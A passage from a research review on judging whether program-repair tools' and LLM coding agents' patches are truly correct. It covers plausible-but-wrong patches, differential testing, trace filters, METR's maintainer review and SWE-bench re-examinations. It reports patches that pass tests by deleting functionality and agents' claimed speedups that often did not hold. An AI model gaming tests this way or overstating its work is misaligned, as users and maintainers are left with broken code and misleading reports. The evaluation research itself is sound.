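| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The first score rises from 40% to 100% as the number of attempts grows, even though the patches are the same in every row. A user still has to choose one patch and can't tell C from E using the supplied tests.

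Two tools with the same pass@1 score can score differently when given more attempts. Suppose one tool has a 10% chance of fixing any given bug on each independent attempt, while another always fixes the same 10% of bugs and never fixes the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With ten attempts per bug, the first reaches 65% and the second stays at 10%.

The best of *k* attempts is meaningful to a user only if the tests are available before a patch has to be chosen. Meta's repair agent starts from a failing test, so software could run that test on ten patches and keep one that passes. Pass@10 would then describe what the tool could deliver on that test, provided it generated ten patches. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests came with the developers' fix, so someone with a newly reported bug has no such test and needs another way to choose.

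Choosing well among several patches can make a large difference, as the ensemble method in *LLVM-Bench* showed. An evaluation of a tool that makes several attempts should therefore let the tool choose its final patch without the hidden tests, and score only that patch. Jimenez and colleagues generated one patch per task, so they didn't need a way to choose.

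## The case for checking behaviour that the supplied tests miss

A repair tool that can run the tests will usually keep trying edits until one passes. Because the tests were used to choose the patch, passing them is no longer independent evidence that the patch is right. Researchers in automated program repair therefore call such a patch plausible, and ask for separate evidence before they call it correct. They took this position years before LLMs, after re-examining their field's published repairs.

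### From repaired to merely plausible

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how GenProg searches for repairs by guided trial and error. GenProg finds code that runs during the failing tests, then deletes some of it or copies in lines from elsewhere in the same program. It runs the tests on each variant, combines variants that pass many of them, and stops when one passes them all. GenProg's developers counted such a variant as a repair, and on that basis reported repairing 55 of 105 defects.

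When Qi and colleagues re-ran the 414 patches behind that figure, only 110 gave the right outputs on the test inputs, and only 5 were correct. Weak checks were partly responsible. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, and 137 of the 155 patches passed despite producing wrong outputs. For the PHP language, the test script was itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched version. If a patch broke PHP badly enough to crash the script, the harness counted the crash as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches gave the right outputs on the test inputs.

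Better scripts would have caught those patches, but not the 105 that were wrong despite producing the right output for every test input. Nearly all of them deleted functionality. Often only one test used a feature, and deleting the feature made that failing test pass. Patches for one libtiff defect removed a faulty overflow check, which reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code.

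Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, forces a condition to be true or false, or makes a function return early. On the same 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found 18 and 2. Kali did at least as well as GenProg on both counts, even though only GenProg could write new logic.

Qi and colleagues also gave GenProg corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed its wrong patches. It then produced 13 new patches, all wrong. Once they added tests for those too, it produced none. The stronger tests stopped GenProg from reporting false repairs but didn't help it find real ones, probably because its edits could produce few correct patches.

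### Scoring repairs on held-out tests

Smith and colleagues wanted to measure how well repairs carry over to tests the tool hasn't used. That requires many faulty programs, each with two good test suites written independently, and large projects rarely have a second suite. They instead used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs assigned as homework in an introductory course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements. A test generator, with some manual help, produced the other, which exercised every branch of a model solution.

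A tool repairs the program using one test suite, and the researchers then run the result on a second, held-out suite. If the patch passes everything in the first suite and fails something in the second, it has overfitted. GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, were unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed. On programs that already passed most tests, they were as likely to break a test as to fix one. Patches were better when the suite used for repair covered more of the code, and when it came from the instructor instead of being generated. Trimming a patch to its smallest working form made no difference.

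The students also overfitted to the instructor's tests, even though they saw only how many tests their latest submission had passed. The tools did no worse than the students.

The programs in this experiment are tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the rates it found may not apply to real projects. A held-out suite, like the supplied tests, also checks only a sample of a program's behaviour.

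### How rare correct patches can be

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, compared the number of plausible patches with the number of correct ones. They studied SPR and Prophet, two tools that build candidate patches from templates, such as adding a condition to an `if` statement, and test the most promising first. They used 69 of GenProg's 105 defects, excluding 36 that turned out to be deliberate changes in functionality. For each defect, they varied which edits the tools could make and how many places they could edit.

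For 45 of the 69 defects, no setting's search space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, none contained more than one correct patch. Plausible patches were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. PHP was the exception, with a ratio in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other project's.

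They also found that allowing more kinds of edit could make the results worse. It put correct patches for more defects within reach, but the tools often found fewer of them. The tools had more candidates to test in the same 12 hours, and a wrong patch was more likely to pass the tests before a correct one was tried.

With the standard settings, correct patches existed for 19 defects. Prophet, which tests candidates in order of how closely they resemble past human fixes, reached a correct patch before any other plausible one for 15 of them. SPR, which orders candidates by hand-written rules, did so for 11. Choosing at random among hundreds of plausible patches would have succeeded far less often, so most of that success came from information outside the tests.

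Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios apply only to these search tools. LLMs propose different patches, so the share that are plausible but wrong must be measured separately. But as with the search tools, sampling more patches from an LLM raises both the chance of getting a correct fix and the chance of getting a wrong one that the tests accept.

### Comparing versions of the program

Writing a second test suite by hand is slow. Differential testing avoids much of this work because software can generate the inputs and another version of the program can supply the expected outputs.

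Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, applied the idea to faults from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their developers' fixes. One of the faulty functions converts text such as "yes" to true or false. It crashed on "tru" because three-letter text could reach the code for four-letter words, which tried to read a fourth letter. A repair tool called Nopol replaced a check for an initial "Y" with one that every text satisfies. This stopped the crash and the tests passed, but the function then returned true for any three-letter text ending in "es".

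Xin and Reiss's tool, DiffTGen, looks for such mistakes in four steps:

1. It locates the statements that the patch changed, and inserts a marker that runs only when the faulty and patched programs would behave differently at that point.
2. A test generator searches for inputs that reach the marker.
3. DiffTGen runs the faulty and patched programs on those inputs and compares their outputs.
4. Where the outputs differ, it runs the developers' fixed version to see which is right. If the patched program is wrong, DiffTGen saves the input and the right answer as a new test.

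For the Nopol patch, it came up with the input "@es". The faulty program correctly returns false, and the patched one returns true.

Xin and Reiss ran DiffTGen on 89 patches, of which they had judged 10 correct and 79 probably wrong. It found inputs that reached the changed code for 72 patches and inputs that produced different outputs for 61. It showed that 39 of the 79 doubtful patches were wrong, and 34 of those broke something that had worked before. The other 40 remain unresolved, because a patch can be wrong even if the tool finds no counterexample. The tool exposed 39 patches when it ran thirty one-minute searches, but 27 when it ran a single half-hour search.

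Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, compared patches only with the developers' fixed version, not with the faulty program. They ran two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, on the fixed version and recorded what it did on each input as the expected result. They ran every test three times on that version and threw out any that failed. Then they ran the remaining 4.5 million tests on 638 patches from 14 repair tools, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed even one.

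Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of those patches wrong. The generated tests caught 274 of them, or 72%, and DiffTGen caught 143. One reason for the gap is that DiffTGen compares only output values, while the tests of Ye and colleagues also detect when a program raises an error it shouldn't or fails to raise one it should. Wu and colleagues point out that the two methods also differed in search time and other settings, so the totals don't show how much any one difference contributed.

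The generators caught only 9 of 37 wrong patches to the Closure compiler. Its inputs have a complicated structure that random generation seldom gets right, so the tests reached much less of the code. When a program's inputs are hard to generate, passing this kind of test is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

### Why a difference is not yet a verdict

Ye and colleagues also ran their tests on the 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, and 16 patches failed. They inspected all 16 and found that ten had been mislabelled, and the original researchers agreed. Two of the ten inserted the right statement one or two lines too early, an error that someone reading the code would be unlikely to notice but that made the program run out of memory on some inputs.

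The other six were false alarms, and they had several causes:

- One test set a numerical tolerance to about −1,397. A tolerance has to be positive, but nothing in the code told the generator so.
- Two patches raised the right error from a different function.
- One patch computed a sum of logarithms that the developers' version looked up in a table, and the results differed in the last digit.
- Two tests ran into shortcomings of the developers' own fix. In one of these cases the patch reported an invalid number that the developers' version silently ignored, so the patch was arguably better.

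Ye and colleagues report 6 false alarms among 257 patches, or 2.3%. That rate makes the method look a little better than it is, because 160 of the patches had the same code as the developers' fix and could hardly fail. Among the 87 correct patches with different code, the rate is about 7%. Someone who rejected all 16 flagged patches without checking them would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

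When a patch and the reference patch behave differently on an input, one can conclude that the patch is wrong only if one knows that the input is legitimate and that the requirement, rather than the developers' habits, determines the correct result. If the booking project had no rule about reversed ranges, a patch that returned an error for 3 to 1 March would differ from the reference patch without being wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of LLM agents' patches in which inspectors could not decide whether the patch was wrong for most of the differences they examined.

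### Comparing execution traces

Differential testing in this form needs the developers' fix, which doesn't exist yet when someone reports a new bug. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017) proposed a filter that works without it. They assumed that a correct patch barely changes how the program runs on tests that already passed, but does change how it runs on tests that failed.

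One of their examples is a patch by jKali, a Java version of Kali, for a charting library that raised an error when drawing a chart with no data. The patch makes the drawing function return immediately. The failing test and a related test that already passed checked only that drawing raised no error, so both passed with a program that no longer drew anything. A record of the statements executed in the second test shows the change, because the original program ran all its drawing code and the patched one skipped it.

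The filter, usually known as PATCH-SIM, first generates up to 20 new inputs that reach the patched code. Nobody has said what the right outputs are, so it runs each input on the faulty program and classes it as passing or failing according to which of the supplied tests ran most similarly. It then runs all the tests, old and new, before and after the patch, and measures how far apart the two runs are:

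distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |LCS(*a*, *b*)| / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the lists of statements executed in the two runs, and the bars mean the length of a list. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list you can get from both *a* and *b* by deleting items. If a run of ten statements loses its last four because of an early return, the distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if any passing test has a distance of 0.25 or more. It also rejects one if the largest distance among the passing tests is at least as large as the average distance among the failing tests.

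Xiong and colleagues tried this on 139 plausible patches from earlier repair tools. The method removed 62 of the 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. Comparing runs of the supplied tests, without any new inputs, removed 54 of the 62.

They then ran the filter on 194 patches by the projects' own developers, and it rejected 16 of them (8.2%). In 10 of the 16, the program behaved almost as before on the passing tests but ran different statements, for example by calling another function that does the same job. The perfect score on the 29 correct patches is therefore less reassuring, because a filter with an 8.2% chance of rejecting each correct patch independently would still keep all 29 about one time in twelve.

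### Filters on unfamiliar patches

Wu and colleagues describe a later study that ran nine patch checkers on 1,988 plausible patches from a newer repair tool, PraPR, of which only 83 were correct. Checkers that relied on similarity or machine learning did worse than they had on the older patches, and those that ran the code rejected some correct patches that made complex edits. PATCH-SIM could handle only some of the patches, and the table compares its results on those with the results of Xiong and colleagues. The last two columns give the share of patches that were correct before and after filtering.

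| Patches | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier repair tools | 62 of 110 | 0 of 29 | 21% | 38% |
| Developers | – | 16 of 194 | – | – |
| PraPR | 210 of 493 | 3 of 10 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Ten correct patches are too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely. Still, the filter was almost no help in finding a correct patch among the PraPR patches. After it discarded 213 of them, about 98% of the rest were wrong.

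A filter can also leave its user worse off. Another study that Wu and colleagues describe counted how often the top-ranked patch for a bug was correct in the output of ten repair tools. The count was 176 without a filter and 127 with PATCH-SIM, because PATCH-SIM discarded correct patches that had ranked first. A newer filter, PRISM, raised the count to 185. Both filters would have looked useful if the study had counted only the wrong patches they removed.

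Checks for crashes and memory errors don't need a developer's fix, since a program should hardly ever crash, but they can miss most wrong patches in languages that prevent memory misuse. Wu and colleagues report that one such checker, Opad, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches in its own evaluation. Opad was designed for C, which lets programs misuse memory. When Xiong and colleagues adapted it to Java, which prevents most such errors, it caught none of their 110 wrong patches, and only 3 after they gave it more inputs.

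None of these results show how well the filters would work on patches by current LLM agents, which may span several files. Wu and colleagues argue that a checker tuned on small template edits needs to be validated again before anyone relies on it for such patches.

### Machine-checked proof

Tests and traces cover only the inputs that someone runs, whereas a proof can cover all possible inputs. Someone must first state the required property in a formal language, and a person or a model then writes a proof that the code has it. A program called a proof checker checks every step. If it accepts the proof, no input within the stated scope can violate the property, provided the formal description matches how the code runs.

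The value of such a proof depends on the property proved. One could easily prove that patch E of the booking program never returns a negative number, but this is also true of patches B, C and D, and of the faulty code they were meant to repair. Requiring 0 for every reversed range rules out D but still allows B and C. Only E satisfies the complete rule, which also requires any other range to return the number of days including both ends.

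Few projects have written their rules down in this form. In March 2014, Smith and colleagues found that 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in Debian, a large collection of free software, depended on the most popular Python library for stating what code must do. Researchers can write specifications themselves for small programs, as they did in a study described by Wu and colleagues, which then used a tool to search for violations. But a time-limited search that finds no violations doesn't prove that a program meets its specification.

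Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which the model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found, so the proof applied to the repaired code.

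One of the results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No test suite could establish that, because there are far too many inputs to try. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and it doesn't show that the library computes the right answers. A drawing function that returns immediately, like the one jKali produced, would satisfy the same kind of property, since code that never runs cannot misuse memory. To rule out that patch, someone would have to write a property specifying what the finished chart must show.

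## The case for asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

Tests and proofs can check only the requirements that somebody has written down. Projects also have unwritten requirements, such as which functions other programs depend on, how the code should report errors and which shortcuts have caused trouble before. Maintainers know these things, and they will have to read, extend and debug the code for years. Some evaluators therefore ask whether a maintainer would merge the patch. In their view, a rejected patch fixes nothing for the project's users, even if it passes every test.

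Unlike merge rates in everyday use, a controlled review can measure how often maintainers and tests disagree, because maintainers judge a fixed set of patches whose test results are already known.

### METR's review of SWE-bench patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published such a review in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

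METR put each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood before the original fix, and asked the maintainers to review it on GitHub as they normally would, either accepting it or requesting changes. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, but not who or what had written them. It also deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, both of which helped the models.

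The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, without knowing which patches were the references. The projects had already merged these patches, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the reviews and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

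METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

METR reports the average gaps in the last row of this table. The rates above them follow from those gaps and the 68% baseline.

| Average over the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
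|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Maintainer would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

Maintainers would therefore turn away about 61% of the test-passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment. METR's own summary is "roughly half".

The adjustment is rough. It assumes that maintainers are as likely to mistakenly reject a good AI patch as a good human one, and it doesn't correct for bad patches that they mistakenly accept. METR also calculated its standard error of 2.7 points as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. This would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, which is still well above zero.

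Fussiness over small details doesn't seem to explain the gap either. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the reference patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The evidence on trends is much weaker. From older to newer models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. The gap between the test score and the acceptance rate appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

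METR also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the change. Both figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Rejected patches and wrong patches

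The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons are evidence that a patch is incorrect. A maintainer could reject a correct patch, such as the booking program's patch E, over its style, so the 24.2-point gap is not an estimate of how many wrong patches the tests accept.

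The mix of reasons also differed between models. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the maintainers also found more that passed without fixing the issue. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. Someone choosing a model would want to know which kind of failure to expect, and a single merge rate doesn't show that.

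An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found an even wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none of them ready to merge. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

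The two comparisons can't show whether agents improved in between. The 2025 reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and they required tests and documentation. The human patches in the 2025 comparison averaged over 500 changed lines, against about 17 in the later one. The 2025 reviewers also didn't judge the developers' own patches, so there is no human baseline for that comparison.

The March 2026 review has limits. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a reference patch. The project's automated checks no longer ran on the old code, so the reviewers worked without them. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

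The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't present its result as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeed when the agent acts on review comments until the patch meets the reviewers' expectations.

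### Turning review comments into tests

Tests can check some of what reviewers ask for. One pull request to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, let users leave certain extra fields out of the output. The first version worked, but a reviewer pointed out that it changed a public interface that other programs might use, and suggested adding a new parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are left out, and another that code written for the old interface still runs.

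He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, built a benchmark of 303 tasks from such comments, in four steps:

1. A language model extracted explicit requests from review comments on merged pull requests. Filters removed requests about naming, formatting or documentation, and any that were too vague to test.
2. An agent found a suitable place in another project, inserted a bug there and wrote a functional test that exposed it.
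3. The agent wrote a constraint test for the reviewer's request and two sample repairs, one that passed both tests and one that passed only the functional test. The second shows that a patch can fix the bug and still ignore the request.
4. People inspected every task that survived automated checks.

Four models attempted each task twice, once with the reviewer's request in the instructions and once without it. The third and fifth columns give the number and share of bug-fixing patches that also met the request.

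| Model | Fixed the bug, request given | Also met the request | Fixed the bug, request withheld | Also met the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 (70.5%) | 229 | 125 (54.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 (64.4%) | 212 | 115 (54.2%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 (64.2%) | 217 | 110 (50.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 (46.4%) | 48 | 10 (20.8%) |
| Total | 644 | 423 (65.7%) | 706 | 360 (51.0%) |

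When the agents didn't know about the request, about half of their working fixes violated it. That figure may fairly predict how a reviewer would react, but it is a harsh measure of the agents, who could only guess what the reviewer wanted. When they did have the request, 221 of their 644 working fixes still failed to meet it, which is harder to excuse. Every model also fixed fewer bugs when given the request, although each made only one attempt per task in each condition.

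Many of these requests concern behaviour. About half involve error handling, for example whether the error message for an unsupported data type names that type. Nearly half involve data formats, metadata or types, and a request can belong to more than one group. A patch that breaks a public interface is also incorrect in the ordinary sense, because it changes something that should have stayed the same. Maintainers' demands and correctness therefore overlap more than the phrase "code quality" suggests. *SWE-Gate* can't measure demands such as readability, because its filters removed whatever a test couldn't check.

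### Running speed

Two patches can pass the same tests and run at different speeds. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 262 issues with at least two different test-passing patches, counting the developers' own. They ran each issue's fail-to-pass test repeatedly on every patch. The patches differed significantly in the number of processor instructions on 42% of the issues and in running time on 35%.

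The models ranked very differently than they did by issues resolved. In the third column, a figure below 100% means the model's patches used fewer computing resources when run than the developers' patches did.

| Model | Issues resolved | Running cost relative to the developers' patches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.2% | 101.7% |
| GPT 5.6 | 82.0% | 97.5% |
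| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.4% | 97.9% |

The average differences are only a few per cent, too small to matter to most projects, but individual cases can matter more. On one issue, running time varied more than twofold among three ways of making the repair, and the two slower ones brought back a large dependency that the developers had deliberately removed. The fail-to-pass tests are also a limited measure of speed because their inputs are small and chosen to check correctness. Peng and colleagues had to leave out tests that read files or use a network, where a slow patch might do the most harm.

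Speed is also hard for a maintainer to judge by reading. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 merged pull requests in which agents had claimed to make a program faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, 3 fell short of it, and 9 gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. A merge doesn't guarantee tidy code either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that many merged pull requests added new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, though they often removed old ones too.

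### How far reviewers agree

METR assigned each patch to one maintainer, so it couldn't tell how often two maintainers would have disagreed. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) measured disagreement between reviewers. As mentioned earlier, all five reviewers agreed on 118 of 189 patches. The reviewers came from a pool of 35 professional developers, none of whom had to maintain the code. They saw each patch beside the project's own fix and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two were equivalent.

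Much of the remaining disagreement came from reviewers who were unsure. For 37 of the other 71 patches, at least one reviewer answered "I don't know" and everyone else called the patch wrong. Without that option, the unsure reviewers would have had to guess, and the results would have overstated the disagreement. A majority chose the same label for 187 of the 189 patches.

Having several reviewers also catches mistakes. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority to look at the patch again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to match the majority. If any of the five had been the only reviewer, their mistake would have become the patch's label.

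They used the same data to check the labels that researchers give to patches from their own tools and from competing ones. These labels matched the majority's for 166 of the 187 patches. The researchers had called 10 wrong patches correct and 2 correct patches wrong, and had left 9 undecided. The majority had judged 152 patches wrong and only 35 correct, so the error rate was about 6% in both directions, which doesn't suggest a bias towards success.

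People also found faults that generated tests missed. Of the 152 patches that the majority called wrong, the test generators DiffTGen and Randoop together exposed 51. The tests did settle a few cases that the researchers had mislabelled or left undecided.

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all the patches are of one kind. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), three students judged each of 174 patches, and all three agreed on 153 of them, or 88%. But the tools' authors had already labelled every patch correct, so students who answered "yes" without reading anything would have agreed even more often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

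κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of patches on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each independently labeled a random 90% of patches correct, they would agree on 82% of them on average. Actual agreement of 88% would then give a kappa of only 0.33. In the study by Le and colleagues, the average kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.69.

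Agreement can be much lower when reviewers decide for themselves what a good fix requires. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied bugs at Google found by sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors and similar faults while a program runs. Three of the researchers each wrote their own criteria for five bugs and judged 52 patches that had made the failing test pass. Their agreement was 0.31, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. They then agreed on one written list of requirements for each bug and gave it to three new reviewers, who reached 0.66.

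The new reviewers may have been more alike, but another result also suggests that the criteria affect the verdicts. When the original reviewers judged the same patches again using a colleague's criteria, their kappa with their own earlier verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. Reviewers who share written criteria can still agree on a wrong verdict. If the criteria require a particular way of initialising a variable, for example, everyone who follows them will reject an equally good alternative.

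On a larger set of 115 patches, three reviewers using shared criteria disagreed about 34. Of these disagreements, 15 arose because someone had overlooked a requirement, 9 were over unnecessary changes, 8 came from unclear criteria, and only 2 were about whether the code worked.

Blinding, as in METR's review, removes influences that have nothing to do with the patch. Qi, Li and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for agents' performance fixes rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had already merged. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026), respondents said the effort they would spend on AI-written changes depended partly on whether a person had explained the change and would take responsibility for it after the merge. Maintainers can sensibly ask about both, so a blind review is better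 for judging the patch but worse for predicting whether the project would accept it.

### Language models as reviewers

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so some evaluators use a language model instead. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 115 patches and the written requirements, and compared its verdicts with those the reviewers reached after discussion. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57. The model's rejections were much more reliable than its approvals, since the reviewers had accepted only 3 of the 52 patches it rejected but had rejected 22 of the 63 it accepted.

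Kappa fell sharply, to 0.39, when the model had only the reference patch to compare with and not the requirements. A language model drafted the requirements, but people had to correct 44 of the 50 drafts, 10 of them because they followed the reference patch too closely.

On the 81 patches where the human reviewers agreed from the start, the model's kappa rose to 0.75. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) cites Elangovan and colleagues' advice to report such results separately by how much the people agreed. On disputed items, a model can match the majority more closely than the people match each other, which can make it look like a better judge than it is.

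Newer models still accept many doubtful patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the researchers used stricter tests and a manual recheck to label 55 wrong and 35 correct. The models could run code and write their own tests, and a setting controlled how much work they did.

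| Reviewing model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

Some of these acceptances may have been right. A model that checked the labels concluded that for 32 of the 55 "wrong" patches, the issue may not require what the stricter test checks. It found a clear requirement for only 6. The reviewing models made fewer mistakes where the requirement was clear, so the acceptance rates in the table may make them look worse than they are.

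A reviewing model may also remember the official fix. Given only the issue text, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines changed in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. Reviews that relied on such memories accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%), while the others accepted 54 of 117 (46%). The patches in the first group may have been harder to judge, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the model was comparing patches with a remembered fix instead of with the issue.

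Such a reviewer can still be useful as a filter. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six incoming patches is wrong, accepting only those that Opus approves at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. Opus also gave the same verdict on all 20 patches that it reviewed a second time at high effort. Human reviewers are rarely so consistent, but a consistent model will also repeat its mistakes, so a second review by the same model can't replace one by a different reviewer.

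## How many test-passing patches are wrong?

Several teams have re-examined patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Their results imply that anywhere from about 1% to 31% of those patches are wrong. The range is wide mainly because the teams used different extra checks, counted different things and handled doubtful patches differently.

### Reading the patches

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) examined the results of SWE-agent with GPT-4, a leading agent at the time. The benchmark's results file listed 286 of the 2,294 issues (12.47%) as resolved. Every test had passed for 251 of them, according to the logs. Three of the authors compared those 251 patches with the reference patches and sorted them into six groups.

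| Group | Patches |
|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the fix | 82 |
| Incorrect fix | 32 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 |
| Changed different files or functions from the reference patch | 9 |
| Correct, but different from the reference patch | 76 |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference patch | 15 |

They subtracted the 160 patches in the top four rows from the 286, which left 126, or 5.49% of the issues. (Their abstract gives 3.97%, which counts only the 91 patches they judged correct.)

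More than half of the 160 patches were removed because the issue revealed the fix. An agent that copies a fix from the issue can still submit a correct patch. Those cases cast doubt on whether the agent could have found the fix by itself, but they don't show that the tests accepted a wrong patch. If Aleithan and colleagues had removed only the 78 patches they blamed on weak tests, the rate would have fallen to 9.07%.

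Those 78 patches are 31% of the 251, and even that may be too high. A patch that changes a different file isn't necessarily wrong. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect fix, a Django patch that lets programs iterate over an ordered set in reverse, is also doubtful. Aleithan and colleagues object that it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But in Python, iterating over a dictionary in reverse yields its keys, so the two patches, as described, should give the same result.

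In a master's thesis with the same title, Aleithan (2025) reports new labels for the same 251 patches. The number blamed on weak tests fell from 78 to 62 (25% of the patches), and the agent's corrected rate became 4.58%. On the patches for SWE-bench Verified, the share blamed on weak tests fell from 22% to 17%. The patches and tests were the same, so the difference comes entirely from human judgement.

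### PatchDiff

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed, so the researchers ran the rest as well. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. One Django patch, for example, changed how the program encoded session data, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result.

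This is strong evidence because the developers wrote the tests. Wang and colleagues ran the relevant tests 20 times with the reference patch to exclude any that failed at random, and they ignored tests that checked only coding style. Running the wider suite lowered the three tools' resolution rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

They then used differential testing to look for mistakes that the developers' tests had missed. Their program, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It produced such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those patches had passed the wider developer suite.

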